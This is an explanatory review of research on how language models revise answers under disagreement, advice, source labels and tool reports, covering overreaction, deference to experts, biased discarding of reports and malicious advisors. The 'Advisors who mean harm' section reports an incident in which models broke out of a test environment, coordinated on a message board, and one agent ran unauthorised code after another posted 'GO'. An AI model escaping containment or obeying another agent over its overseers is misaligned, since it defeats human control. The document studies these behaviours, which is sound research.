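When Gemma's first answer was hidden from it, its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes if the advisor disagreed, and 1.1 times as far if the advisor agreed. If a model is 80 per cent confident and an advisor who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees, the model's confidence should fall only to 63 per cent. A fall 2.58 times as large would take it to about 37 per cent, and the model would change its answer.

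Gemma overreacted most clearly to advice that should have had no effect. Its prompt described 50 per cent accuracy as "random chance", yet when an advisor with that accuracy disagreed, Gemma changed its answer more than half the time if its confidence was below 0.77.

| Stated accuracy of the advisor | Confidence below which a model should switch | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
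| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gemma therefore responded to an advisor that was right half the time roughly as it should have responded to one that was right 77 per cent of the time. Its behaviour changed abruptly around each confidence threshold, from nearly always switching below it to mostly keeping its answer above it, but in the baseline trials changes became steadily rarer as confidence rose. Gemma switched more often for more accurate advisors, so it did use the stated accuracy, but it also seems to have treated disagreement itself as evidence that it was wrong.

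The gap between the ratios of 2.58 for opposing advice and 1.1 for supporting advice probably exaggerates how differently models treat the two. If a model is 95 per cent confident and an advisor with 70 per cent accuracy agrees, its confidence should rise by about three points. It cannot rise by more than five, so the ratio of actual to warranted change cannot exceed about 1.8. If the advisor disagrees, confidence should fall by six points but could fall by as much as 95, so the ratio can be much higher.

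Even so, supporting advice left Gemma only 0.05 too confident when its answer was hidden, and opposing advice left it 0.30 too unsure. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model showed no confirmation bias, the tendency to give extra weight to evidence that supports one's view. They also doubt that sycophancy alone explains the results, because a model that simply deferred to others would overweight agreement too, and would not become more confident when it saw its own answer. Training on human preferences may still have taught it to defer to objections in particular. They suggest comparing models trained with and without human preferences.

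### Two errors that can cancel out

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models. They made the latitude questions harder for GPT-4o so that it got about 78 per cent right. The table shows the average difference between each model's final confidence in its first answer and the confidence it should have under Bayes' rule.

| Model | No advice, answer hidden | No advice, answer shown | Opposing advice, answer hidden | Opposing advice, answer shown |
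|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.00 | +0.21 | −0.30 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.08 | +0.14 | −0.34 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4o | −0.15 | +0.14 | −0.31 | −0.25 |

Gemma 3 27B looks almost perfectly calibrated if only the last column is considered, because its attachment to its own answer and its overreaction to the advisor happen to be about the same size. The two may not cancel out on any particular question, and a prompt change that affects only one of them will upset the balance. For instance, hiding the first answer more than doubled the smaller Gemma's rate of switching under opposing advice, so it is not a simple cure for stubbornness.

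GPT-4o's overreaction to opposing advice outweighed its tendency to keep its first answer. It changed its answer after such advice in 83.8 per cent of trials when that answer was visible, only slightly less than the 87.9 per cent when it was hidden. Some of its loss of confidence was unrelated to advice, because its confidence was already 0.15 too low in the baseline trials.

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before it answers, also kept its first answer more often when it could see it. It changed 42.6 per cent of its answers when they were hidden from it and 18.1 per cent when they were visible, although Kumaran and colleagues could not measure its confidence and gave it only 150 questions per condition. A small DeepSeek model could not use the advice at all, and changed its answer more often when the advisor agreed than when it disagreed. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive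 Biased Evaluators* reports signs of this bias in tests of 19 models on tasks adapted from human studies, so it is not limited to questions about latitude.

The size of the overreaction is less certain to carry over. A percentage in a prompt is an unusual way to learn about an advisor, and a model may not treat it as it would a track record. Two-option questions with no room to reason are also unlike most conversations. A statistical model that Kumaran and colleagues fitted to Gemma's answers on four-option factual questions did predict Gemma's behaviour on school mathematics problems well. But developers have since replaced all of these models with more capable ones, for which the exact ratios probably differ.

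### What in a challenge does the work

The advisor in these experiments always named the other option, so every objection came with a rival answer. But users often object without proposing an alternative. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) reports an early large test of such objections, the FlipFlop experiment, which challenged ten models of the time on seven classification tasks. The models changed 46 per cent of their answers on average, and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

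Asking models "Are you sure?" lowered their accuracy by 8 points. Saying "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 23, though this expressed disagreement but added no evidence about the answer. All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones. GPT-4, for example, changed 30 per cent of its wrong answers and 10 per cent of its right ones. This fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that models change the answers they are less confident in.

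Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tests the effect of disagreement separately from the effect of a rival answer. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, gave brief answers to 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. Tran then replayed each conversation with different second messages from the user.

| The user's second message | Right answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Accuracy afterwards |
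|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 5 | 0 | 57.0% |
| Agrees | 8 | 2 | 56.5% |
| Disagrees, naming no answer | 71 | 12 | 30.0% |
| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 | 21.5% |
| Disagrees and states a wrong answer | 30 | 0 | 44.5% |
| States the right answer | 10 | 57 | 83.0% |
| Disagrees and states the right answer | 15 | 65 | 84.5% |

Bare disagreement produced a cave rate of 60 per cent and a correction rate of 15 per cent. It made the model leave its answer without helping it find a better one. Naming the right answer repaired 70 to 80 per cent of the errors, whether or not the user also said that the model was wrong. (At least 80 per cent of the right answers apparently lost when the user disagreed and stated the right answer were grading errors.)

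Disagreement can make a model abandon its answer, and a rival answer determines which one it switches to. Disagreement alone made the model abandon 71 right answers, nearly as many as when the challenge plainly stated a wrong answer. Tran concludes that the model changes its answer because the challenge names another one, not because of the disagreement. That fits the cases where the model corrected a wrong answer, but it doesn't explain why disagreement alone made it abandon right ones.

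A rival answer can make a model drop a correct one even when the user doesn't disagree. Nikeghbal and colleagues told models only that some reasoning supported another choice, and this still overturned 23.4 per cent of GPT-5.1's right answers and 97.3 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's. On average, ten sentences of argument were hardly more effective than one (50.2 per cent against 48.4), so the models cannot have been responding mainly to the amount of reasoning.

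The errors that remained after a request to answer again were hard to correct. Repeating the request until the fifth turn corrected two of Qwen's 81 such errors, and asking in a fresh chat corrected none. The fresh chat was a weak test, because the model always chose its most probable next word and would normally give the same answer. When Tran allowed it to decline, it declined 94 per cent of these questions, but also 62 per cent of those it had been getting right. Telling the model the right answer corrected 75 to 95 per cent of the errors, depending on the wording.

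Tran also gave four models a sentence retrieved from documents about each question. The models corrected 67 to 76 per cent of their persistent errors when the sentence contained the right answer, and at most 12 per cent when it didn't. After reading a sentence without the right answer, they also kept only 30 to 78 per cent of the answers they had previously got right. A system that looks something up whenever a user objects could therefore lose more right answers than it gains, if its searches often fail to find the right answer.

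These results seem to conflict with Lee's, in which a bare challenge led Qwen3 to correct 43.2 per cent of its wrong answers on exam questions. The main difference is probably that Lee let the model write a long reply, whereas Tran asked for a short phrase. Tran says the experiments do not rule out that a model could correct itself by reconsidering step by step. On school mathematics problems, where working through the steps matters most, Tran's model gave 188 wrong answers in the short format and corrected 14 of them when asked again.

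The questions also differed. Lee's had four options, so a model that abandons a wrong answer has a fair chance of picking the right one, while a trivia question has countless wrong answers. Reasoning may also help less with trivia, since a model that never learned a fact cannot deduce it. A bare challenge can therefore prompt a useful check when the model has relevant knowledge and room to reason, but otherwise it mostly makes the model doubt its answer.

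More room to reason does not fully solve the problem. With the longer limit, Qwen3 still abandoned 11.3 per cent of the right answers it had held with at least 90 per cent confidence. Lee also found that it abandoned 38.7 per cent of its right answers when the limit cut its reply short and 12.4 per cent when it finished. The cut-off replies may have ended while the model was still reconsidering its answer, although harder questions probably also produce longer replies, which are more likely to hit the limit.

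Larger commercial models have shown the same weakness, though different challenges trigger it. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, then replied with either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!". GPT-5.2 abandoned 72 of its 133 right answers after "Are you sure?" but only 30 after "You are wrong!". Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite, abandoning 9 of 131 after the first reply and 93 after the second. Gemini 3 Pro abandoned 2 and 14 of its 169, respectively. Neither GPT-5.2 nor Sonnet corrected more than 11 wrong answers after either challenge. Newer models have replaced these too, but such opposite reactions to two messages that contain no evidence suggest habits learned in training more than any general judgement about how much weight a challenge deserves.

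Tran's work also complicates any account based on confidence, because different measures of confidence moved in different directions. When the user asked Qwen to answer again, its stated confidence fell by 0.10 on average, while the probability it gave to the words of its answer rose by 0.14. When the user disagreed and proposed a wrong answer, the probability it gave to its current answer being true fell by 0.26, and its stated confidence fell by 0.17. Kumaran and colleagues' ratios describe confidence in only one of these senses. Their switching rates are stronger evidence because they show that the overreaction changed the model's final answers.

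### The comparison with people

People become attached to their own answers in much the same way. In an experiment by Jazayeri and Movshon, which Kumaran and colleagues cite, people first chose between two options for the direction of a cloud of moving dots, then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates leaned towards the option they had just chosen. One explanation is that committing to a choice saves the effort of keeping every possibility in mind. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a model similarly uses its visible answer as a stand-in for the evidence that led to it.

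Confidence also makes people less likely to change a first choice. *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* describes a visual task in which researchers raised people's confidence without making them more accurate. Changes of mind fell most among those whose confidence rose most. Showing Gemma its first answer had a similar effect, raising its confidence for no good reason and making it less likely to change that answer.

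People and models respond differently to opposition. People usually discount advice, including advice from machines. In *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, forecasters gave their own prior beliefs an average weight of 0.86 and a model's prediction 0.14. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* found that people who had already judged whether two faces matched were sceptical when an AI contradicted them. Even when they rightly switched to the AI's answer, they were no more confident than when they made a mistake.

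However, people always know their own first answer, so the fairest comparison is with models that can see theirs. In that condition, the two Gemma models behave somewhat like people, because their attachment to the first answer offsets their overreaction to opposing advice. Only GPT-4o clearly gave opposing advice too much weight overall. The difference between people and models is clearer when there is no first answer to defend. In Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's experiment, people in that position showed little bias, whereas Gemma moved more than twice as far as it should have.

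The tasks differed, since those people were estimating calories from several opinions and Gemma was choosing between two latitudes. But if people and models differ this way more widely, advice that helps people could harm models. People should usually give more weight to those who disagree with them, but following that advice would have made GPT-4o's errors worse.

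## How the source of a correction changes its influence

The advisor in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments was always another language model. In practice, corrections also come from users, experts, reference works and tools, and some of these deserve much more weight than others.

People adjust somewhat for the source of advice. Bailey and colleagues found that they move further towards advisors who seem competent, and it also matters to them whether the advice comes from a person or a machine. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people relied more on advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it. When people estimated someone's weight, they moved 45 per cent of the way towards advice from a computer and 30 per cent towards advice from a person, according to Mimikama's *People's opinions are given less attention than machine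 advice*. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Logg and colleagues also found that experienced forecasters relied on algorithms less than lay people did, which made the forecasters less accurate.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found the opposite preference in people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes. These people lost confidence in it faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistakes, and often chose the human even when the algorithm was better. Both findings would make sense if people expect algorithms to be nearly perfect and so trust an algorithm until they see it fail.

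### The same false claim from different sources

Shapira and colleagues tested how the source affects their two GPT-5.6 and two Claude 5 models. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. They kept the question and the wrong option the same but varied the source, which could be the user ("I believe the answer is..."), a friend or stranger, a professor, a textbook, several experts who agreed, or a lookup tool that the model called itself.

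Models changed their answers far more often when corrected by credible outside sources than by the user, and more often when corrected by the user than by a friend or stranger with no stated expertise. The lookup tool was especially influential, but most models followed the wrong answer nearly as often when the user merely reported that a tool had returned it. The models therefore seem to respond mostly to the kind of evidence a message describes, even when they have only the user's word for it. That is a weakness, because the user may have misread the result or never looked anything up.

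In another test, the prompt stated that an independent source was right 20, 50 or 90 per cent of the time. Models followed the source more often as its stated accuracy rose, as they should. It is harder to tell whether they moved by the right amount, because Shapira and colleagues did not calculate how far each model should have moved given its confidence. Even the 20 per cent source deserved a little weight, because many of the questions had ten options and a random guess at these would be right only 10 per cent of the time.

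The researchers then had the user endorse one wrong option and an outside source, such as a professor, endorse another. They tested each pair of options twice, swapping the endorsements the second time. When models changed their answers, they sided with the more trustworthy source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin. So the models did not automatically favor the user's opinion. But this test shows only how models rank two sources, and a model could rank them correctly while still giving both too much weight.

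### Are models trying to please the user?

The four models Shapira and colleagues tested showed little sign of agreeing with users less when only a private grader would see the answer. They should have agreed less in that case if they were agreeing to win users' approval.

That result would mean little if the models had ignored the message about who would read the answer. To check, the researchers asked the models who would receive the output and what determined the score. They also added a small game to the factual question. In one version, choosing RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while SAFE earned 0.4 points in either case. Earning the most points required choosing RELAY when the user received the response and SAFE when only the grader did. The models passed these checks, so they could use the information about the audience when their score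 depended on it.

The test is therefore good evidence that models don't adjust their factual answers to please whoever is reading, but it cannot rule out that they seek approval in ordinary conversations. In both conditions, the prompt said that only correctness affected the model's score. This may have suppressed approval-seeking even when the user could see the answer, and real users rarely give such an instruction. The test also doesn't explain why a user's unsupported claim sways models more than the same claim from the user's friend. Models may assume that users know something about their own questions, or training may have made them defer to users in particular. The models answered with a single letter, so the test didn't measure flattery or praise.

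### Experts, friends and other models

*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) has the most detailed comparison of human and machine sources. It tested four models on 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three sets: BoolQ (questions about a passage), StrategyQA (questions that need several steps of reasoning) and ETHICS (moral judgements). The prompt also included an answer attributed to one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models. That answer was right half the time, regardless of the source.

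Models followed experts more than they followed the other groups, and larger groups had more influence. In a second experiment, one human and one language model gave opposite answers. The last two columns below cover only the trials in which the model being tested changed the answer it had given without advice.

| Questions | Followed nine experts who were wrong | Followed nine language models that were wrong | Changes that sided with an expert against a model | Changes that sided with a friend against a model |
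|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 36.5% | 16.0% | 91% | 40% |
| StrategyQA | 39.0% | 15.5% | 95% | 38% |
| ETHICS | 63.9% | 38.7% | 81% | 28% |

Describing the human as an "expert" instead of a "friend" multiplied the odds that a changed answer moved towards the human's position by 14.45 (95 per cent interval 10.99 to 19.02). But changes were uncommon. On BoolQ, models changed 7 per cent of their answers when the human was described as an expert and 4 per cent when described as a friend.

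The figures for following wrong advice include questions that the models would have got wrong anyway. The models answered 88 to 90 per cent of the BoolQ questions correctly without advice, so they would have given the same wrong answer as the advice about 11 per cent of the time. Wrong advice from nine language models raised that rate by only about five percentage points, while wrong advice from nine experts raised it by about 25.

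It is less clear that following the experts was a mistake. The experts were right only half the time, but the models could not know this, and agreement among nine experts is usually strong evidence. Bajaj and Tiganj measured the effect on Llama 3.3 70B's probabilities for the BoolQ questions. When nine experts gave a wrong answer, its log odds rose by 7.97, compared with 3.70 for nine language models and 2.31 for nine friends. An ideal observer would make the same 7.97 shift if the nine experts were independent and each was right 71 per cent of the time, which is a modest accuracy for an expert. This comparison is rough because a language model's unadjusted probabilities can be far too extreme. The stronger reason to call following the experts a mistake is that BoolQ supplies the passage needed to answer each question, and a model should rarely need experts to interpret the passage.

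Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, asked five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and law, and included in each prompt an excerpt meant to settle the answer. After the model answered, either an anonymous assistant or one "specialized in the domain" gave the opposite answer without a reason. GPT-4o mini abandoned 10.0 per cent of its right answers when the assistant was anonymous and 16.9 per cent when it was labelled a specialist. The specialist label made four of the five models change more answers, but the effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.2 percentage points for GPT-4o mini to a gain of 2.4 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

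When both assistants gave the same two-sentence argument, the label still raised the share of changed answers by 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points in three older models and by an average of 2.0 points in four newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8. These effects are much smaller than those in the other two studies, perhaps because a model relies less on who is speaking when it can see the argument. The studies also differ in other ways that could explain the gap.

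Disagreement lowered the accuracy of all five main models, by up to 16.1 points when it came from the supposed expert. But Tang and Lin had the source contradict every answer, and the models were initially right more than 80 per cent of the time, so the expert was usually wrong. The losses therefore show the harm done by a source that always disagrees, whereas a real expert would do less harm and might improve accuracy.

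Small changes to the description of the source also had large effects. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 7.8 per cent of its answers with the original description, but only 1.4 per cent when "but they may be wrong" was added, even though that is true of every expert. Adding a good track record to the original description, which is more informative, raised the share only to 8.8 per cent. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.6 Terra also responded more to the caveat than to the track record, while Gemini 2.5 Flash responded more to the track record.

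### Do models undervalue people?

*Human aversion?* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) seems to contradict the finding that models favour human experts. It reports that GPT-4 gives human predictions less weight than machine predictions and penalises human errors more heavily.

In each round, GPT-4 saw two predictions and how accurate each source had been in the previous round, then made a prediction of its own. The prompt described both sources as human, both as machine-learning models, one as each, or neither as anything in particular. Feng and colleagues calculated the weight on a source from how close GPT-4's final prediction was to it:

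weight on source 1 = distance to source 2 / (distance to source 1 + distance to source 2)

When both sources had fairly large errors, labelling a source as human lowered the weight given to it by 1.5 points out of 100, a statistically significant but very small effect. The baseline was an estimated weight of about 61, for an unlabelled source that made no error in the previous round. Labelling a source as a machine had no significant effect.

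The results do not support the claim about harsher punishment. In the paper's table, each unit of error in the previous round reduced the weight GPT-4 gave a human by 0.289 points and a machine by 0.301. These reductions are practically the same, and if anything GPT-4 punished the machine more.

However, the design could have hidden a larger preference. The weights on the two sources always add up to 100, so when both sources are human, their average is 50 no matter how GPT-4 divides the weight. The analysis appears to pool these rounds with those comparing a human and a machine, which would make the difference look smaller.

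GPT-4 also had no first estimate to defend, so the experiment shows how it combines two forecasts, not how it responds to a correction. It still showed a slight preference for the machine when the human had no stated expertise. This is compatible with Bajaj and Tiganj's results, where models that changed their answers sided with another language model more often than with a friend. Neither study found that models trusted a source more because it was human. Bajaj and Tiganj found that models did trust experts more, but Feng and colleagues did not test an expert label.

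In that experiment, GPT-4 gave humans and machines similar trust scores but weighted their predictions slightly differently. Other studies have found much larger gaps between how models rate a source and how they use it.

### Recognising an unreliable source

The prompts in these experiments mostly stated how good the source was. A model that searches the web often sees only the name of a website and has to judge its quality from what it already knows. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested how well 13 models make this judgment, using 132 news sites with published reliability ratings. They chose the sites so that popular ones were as likely to be unreliable as obscure ones.

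The researchers asked each model a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. They then told it that one of the sites gave a different figure and asked again. The site's figure was either correct or too high or too low by a factor of two or three. The size of the change in the model's answer correlated only very weakly with the site's popularity (0.07) and reliability (0.03).

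Correlations like these could miss a real effect, because the questions had answers of very different sizes. A fairer measure compares two sites that made the same claim about the same question. Models changed their answers more for the more reliable site in 51 or 52 per cent of these comparisons, when chance would give 50. Larger and newer models did no better, although the test included none newer than GPT-5. Telling two of the models that they had found the claim themselves in a web search did not help either.

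The models could distinguish reliable sites from unreliable ones moderately well, but they hardly used this ability when changing their answers unless they had just rated the sites, and even then they used it only partly. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked them to rate each site before answering again, their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published ones. The size of their changes then had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings.

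This fits with Shapira and colleagues' results, in which models did respond when the prompt stated a source's accuracy. A developer who knows how reliable a source is should probably say so in the prompt instead of expecting the model to infer it from the name. That may not be enough, though. Khan et al. (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found that models' preferences for particular sources can outweigh the content and persist when models are prompted to avoid them.

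Models can also detect that a claim is unreliable and still rely on it. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested six models on professional questions where several sources disagreed and one gave fabricated statistics, such as an impossibly narrow confidence interval. The models reliably detected the fabrication when shown it alone. When they had to combine the sources, they treated the statistics as valid, sometimes after pointing out the problem while reasoning.

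### Reports that models discard

The way a source is described can also make a model ignore its report completely. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which a model had to judge whether a chip came from a mostly red or a mostly blue urn. Another participant drew a second chip from the same urn and reported its colour. The reports were true 80 per cent of the time, but the model had to estimate this itself.

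Suppose that 70 per cent of the chips in the red urn and 30 per cent of those in the blue urn are red, and that either urn is equally likely to have been chosen. If a participant who reports colors correctly 80 per cent of the time reports a red chip, the probability of the red urn should rise from 50 to 62 per cent. If the model estimates that the participant is right only half the time, it will treat the report as worthless and leave the probability at 50 per cent.

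Models often rated a participant's reliability at exactly 50 per cent, which meant discarding the report, and how often they did so depended on how the participant was described. GPT-5.6 Luna, set to reason at length, discarded 46 per cent of reports from participants described as Black and 9 per cent of reports from those described as white. Among the reports it kept, it rated Black participants as slightly more reliable (85 against 81 per cent), so comparing only those ratings would have hidden the disparity. Models also discarded more reports when given an irrelevant detail, such as that the participant was left-handed, than when given no description.

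Claude Opus 5 never discarded a report, Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded about three quarters of the reports from each group, and GPT-5.6 Terra discarded more reports from white participants. The most common justification for discarding a report was that the participant had no track record. That is a reason to be uncertain, but not to assume that a stranger reports the wrong colour half the time.

Telling Luna that reports were not always accurate made it discard more of them and widened the gap between Black and white participants. With less reasoning, it had discarded 34 per cent of reports from Black participants and 13 per cent from white participants, and the warning raised these figures to 72 and 37 per cent. Feedback was more effective. When Arnold and colleagues scored the models' estimates over twelve rounds and revealed after each round whether the report was true, the gap in trust fell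 below two percentage points in four of the five setups.

### Advisors who mean harm

Caution is more useful when a source may be trying to mislead the model. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky et al., 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and communicated through a shared message board. One agent had reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and ran unauthorised code.

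Robinson and colleagues studied this influence under controlled conditions by giving six models, acting as agents, 24 tasks that involved finding a safe download among dangerous websites, choosing the best offer among listings that included a scam, or choosing the code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 acted as the advisor. The researchers told it the best choice and instructed it either to help the agent or to mislead it. They told the agent only that the suggestions came from an external advisor.

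The agents completed about 71 per cent of the tasks without advice, 91 per cent with a helpful advisor and 31 per cent with a malicious one. Doing well without advice did not reliably protect a model from malicious advice. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, lost 75 percentage points on the website tasks but only 10 on the code tasks.

The researchers then asked the agents to rate the value of each suggested action from −1 to 1 before seeing its result. The average rating was −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. The agents could therefore usually tell good suggestions from bad ones when asked, but did not use this ability when choosing what to do. Robinson and colleagues attributed this to naive trust, possibly a side effect of training on human preferences, though they did not test where the trust came from.

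Their remedy keeps the advisor's arguments away from the decision. One query extracts the action that the advisor recommends, another rates that action without seeing the arguments, and a third chooses an action as if there had been no advice. The ratings gradually raise or lower an estimate of how useful the advisor is. If the recommended action differs from the agent's own choice, the system follows the advisor only when this estimate is higher than the agent's usual success rate. Robinson and colleagues compared this with a simple warning in the prompt that the advice might be manipulative. Their averages imply these success rates:

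| Protection | Malicious advisor | Helpful advisor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning in the prompt | 49% | 76% |
| Separate queries | 67% | 74% |

An agent that ignored all advice would score about 71 per cent with either advisor. The separate queries come close to this, so they protect the agent largely by making it disregard the advisor. The formula helps to explain why. If the estimate of the advisor's usefulness starts at 0.5, one good suggestion with a rating of v raises it to

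0.5 + 0.25 × v²

For an agent that succeeds 70 per cent of the time, the system follows only advice rated above 0.89. The average helpful suggestion was rated 0.54, which raises the estimate only to 0.57. An advisor can build trust over several steps in the website tasks, but the shopping and code tasks involve a single decision.

Given these averages, an agent protected by separate queries does better than an unprotected one only if at least a third of its advisors are malicious, assuming every failure is equally bad. But installing a virus is usually much worse than missing the best offer, so a developer might want the protection even if malicious advisors are far rarer.

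## How the model's prior and its own checks affect what it accepts

How people respond to advice depends on what it says as well as who gives it. They often keep their estimate when the advice is very close to it, and when they hear several opinions, they tend to ignore those furthest from their own. A language model is more likely to accept an answer that it already found plausible. It may also accept an answer that it would reject if asked to check it.

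### Distance from the first estimate

Yaniv's early experiments suggested that people give advice steadily less weight the further it is from their own estimate. He had sorted the advice into near, intermediate and far, and Schultze and colleagues argued that three categories are too few to show exactly how the weight changes with distance. In their experiments, a computer took each person's first estimate, for example of the distance between two European capitals, and generated advice that differed from it by 5 per cent, 10 per cent and so on, up to 150 per cent in some experiments. Participants believed that the advice came from people who had done the task before.

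As advice got further from people's first estimates, the weight they gave it rose steeply, peaked at a distance of about 64 per cent, and then declined slightly. The curve fitted to all six experiments implies weights of about 0.14 at a distance of 5 per cent, 0.31 at the peak and 0.26 at 150 per cent. A person whose first estimate was 1,000 kilometres would move about 7 kilometres towards advice of 1,050, 200 towards advice of 1,640 and 380 towards advice of 2,500. Distant advice still moved people furthest, even though they gave it slightly less weight than advice at the peak. The decline after the peak is uncertain, because it was statistically significant in only three of the six experiments and not in the combined data.

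In two of the experiments, people kept their first estimate about 80 per cent of the time when the advice differed from it by only 5 per cent. They lost little accuracy by doing this, since following the advice would have changed their estimates only slightly.

People who hear several opinions can also discard the ones furthest from their own. In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky asked 170 students to date historical events, then showed them two, four or eight estimates from other students. The students kept their first estimate in 38 to 40 per cent of trials, although fewer than 5 per cent of first estimates were correct. With four or eight pieces of advice, the rule that best matched their final answers was to discard the one or two opinions furthest from their own and average the rest, which Yaniv and Milyavsky call egocentric trimming.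 The students still reduced their average error by about 30 per cent, but they would have done better by taking the median of all the opinions, or by discarding the opinions furthest from the group's instead of their own.

### When ignoring distant advice makes sense

If errors follow a bell curve, the best weight to give advice depends only on how accurate the judge and the advisor are, not on how far apart their estimates are. The gap does matter if advisors occasionally blunder. Suppose a judge and an advisor both typically miss a date by 20 years, but one piece of advice in ten is a blunder that typically misses by 100. If the two estimates are 30 years apart, the chance that the advice is a blunder is about 5 per cent, and the best weight on it is 0.48. If they are 100 years apart, the chance rises to about 91 per cent and the best weight falls to 0.08.

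This assumes that the judge never blunders. If the judge blunders as often as the advisor, a gap of 100 years shows that somebody is probably badly wrong, but not who, and the best weight is 0.5 again. Other opinions can show who is wrong. When four advisors roughly agree and the judge is 100 years away from them, the judge has probably blundered, but egocentric trimming would still discard some of the advice. A judge should therefore distrust an opinion that is far from everyone else's. Its distance from the judge's own opinion should count against it only if the judge has reason to think that they make fewer large mistakes than the others.

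### Starting from probabilities

Before it receives any advice, a model doing a sum gives some probability to many numbers. It may give one wrong answer a fairly high probability and another, equally far from the correct answer, almost none. Kawada and Kellis studied how these initial probabilities affect what a model accepts. They ran more than ten million trials on twelve open models from the Llama, Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families. The trials covered eight domains: arithmetic, word problems, linear equations, logic puzzles, physics, molecular biology, quantum systems and genetics.

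Kawada and Kellis use a simple law to describe how a model responds to the calculator that reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, instead of 127:

final log-odds = prior weight × initial log-odds + push from the evidence

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds of the proposed answer, 137, against the right one, 127. They are positive if 137 is more probable, negative if 127 is, and zero if the two are equal. In symbols, with q for the model's probabilities before the report and p for those after it, the law is

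log [p(137) / p(127)] = (1 + a) × log [q(137) / q(127)] + φ

Here 1 + a is the prior weight and φ is the push. A Bayesian has a prior weight of 1, because the initial log-odds already include everything the Bayesian knew. For example, a push of 1.5 is appropriate for a calculator that gets this sum right 70 per cent of the time and reports 137 in about half of its mistakes.

Suppose the model's initial odds for 137 are 1 to 12, so the log-odds are −2.48. The table shows the effect of a push of 1.5 from these odds, and from initial odds of 12 to 1 in favour of 137.

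| Initial odds of the proposed answer | Initial log-odds | Final log-odds with a prior weight of 1 | Final log-odds with a prior weight of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | −2.48 | −0.98 | +0.51 |
| 12 to 1 | +2.48 | +3.98 | +2.49 |

In the first row, the Bayesian keeps 127, at odds of about 8 to 3, while the model with a prior weight of 0.4 switches to 137, at odds of about 5 to 3. Both give the calculator's answer the same weight, so the model switches because it discounts its prior. In the second row, the calculator confirms 137, but because of the same discount the model assigns 137 a lower probability than it should.

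A low prior weight could therefore help explain why, in experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 changed its confidence far too much when an advisor disagreed and only slightly too much when the advisor agreed. However, the researchers did not fit this law to their data. Gemma's confidence was about right when it received no advice, so the explanation works only if Gemma starts discounting its prior when advice arrives.

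### How low the prior weight was

Kawada and Kellis measured the prior weight using several proposed answers to the same sum. For 4 × 28 + 15, they used 128, 137, 138 and others up to 217. They recorded the probability the model assigned to each number before and after the evidence. The prior weight is the slope of the line relating the log-odds after the evidence to the log-odds before it. If one number's log-odds are 2 units higher than another's before the evidence and 0.8 units higher after it, the prior weight is 0.4.

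All nine models tested on arithmetic gave a weight of between 0.20 and 0.65 to how plausible they had found a proposed answer beforehand. The weight was lower when the answer came from a tool (0.00 to 0.44) than when it came from a user (0.30 to 0.85). For the small Gemma 4 model E4B, it was 0.60 with a user and 0.00 with a tool, so a number's prior plausibility made no difference once a tool had reported it. Every model also accepted a wrong number more often when the user introduced it with "my calculator showed" than with "I believe the answer is".

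A prior weight below 1 means that a model's final probabilities do not follow from its initial ones by Bayes' rule. But raising the weight to 1 might not make its answers more accurate, because the initial probabilities were often badly wrong. On sums where a model had a favourite wrong answer, it initially gave that answer a higher probability than the right one in 77 to 96 per cent of cases, typically by a factor of at least 18. There is good reason for such a model to discount its initial probabilities when a calculator contradicts them. The prompts also did not specify how reliable the calculator was, and ordinary calculators are almost never wrong.

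The discount seems to apply again with each new message. If the prior weight is 0.4, the model's initial log-odds count for 0.16 of their original value after two messages and 0.06 after three. The first message loses weight in the same way, so the order of the messages matters, which it would not for a Bayesian with independent sources. In arithmetic tests, later messages did have more influence, and a second message that agreed with the first added less than the first had. The models also gave little weight to an exact repeat of a message, as they should.

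### Plausible errors and characteristic errors

Kawada and Kellis derived three predictions from the law. The first is that a wrong answer persuades a model more if the model already found it plausible. This held for all nine models tested on arithmetic and eleven of the twelve tested on word problems. A Bayesian would do the same, so the result shows only that the models' prior beliefs still have some influence.

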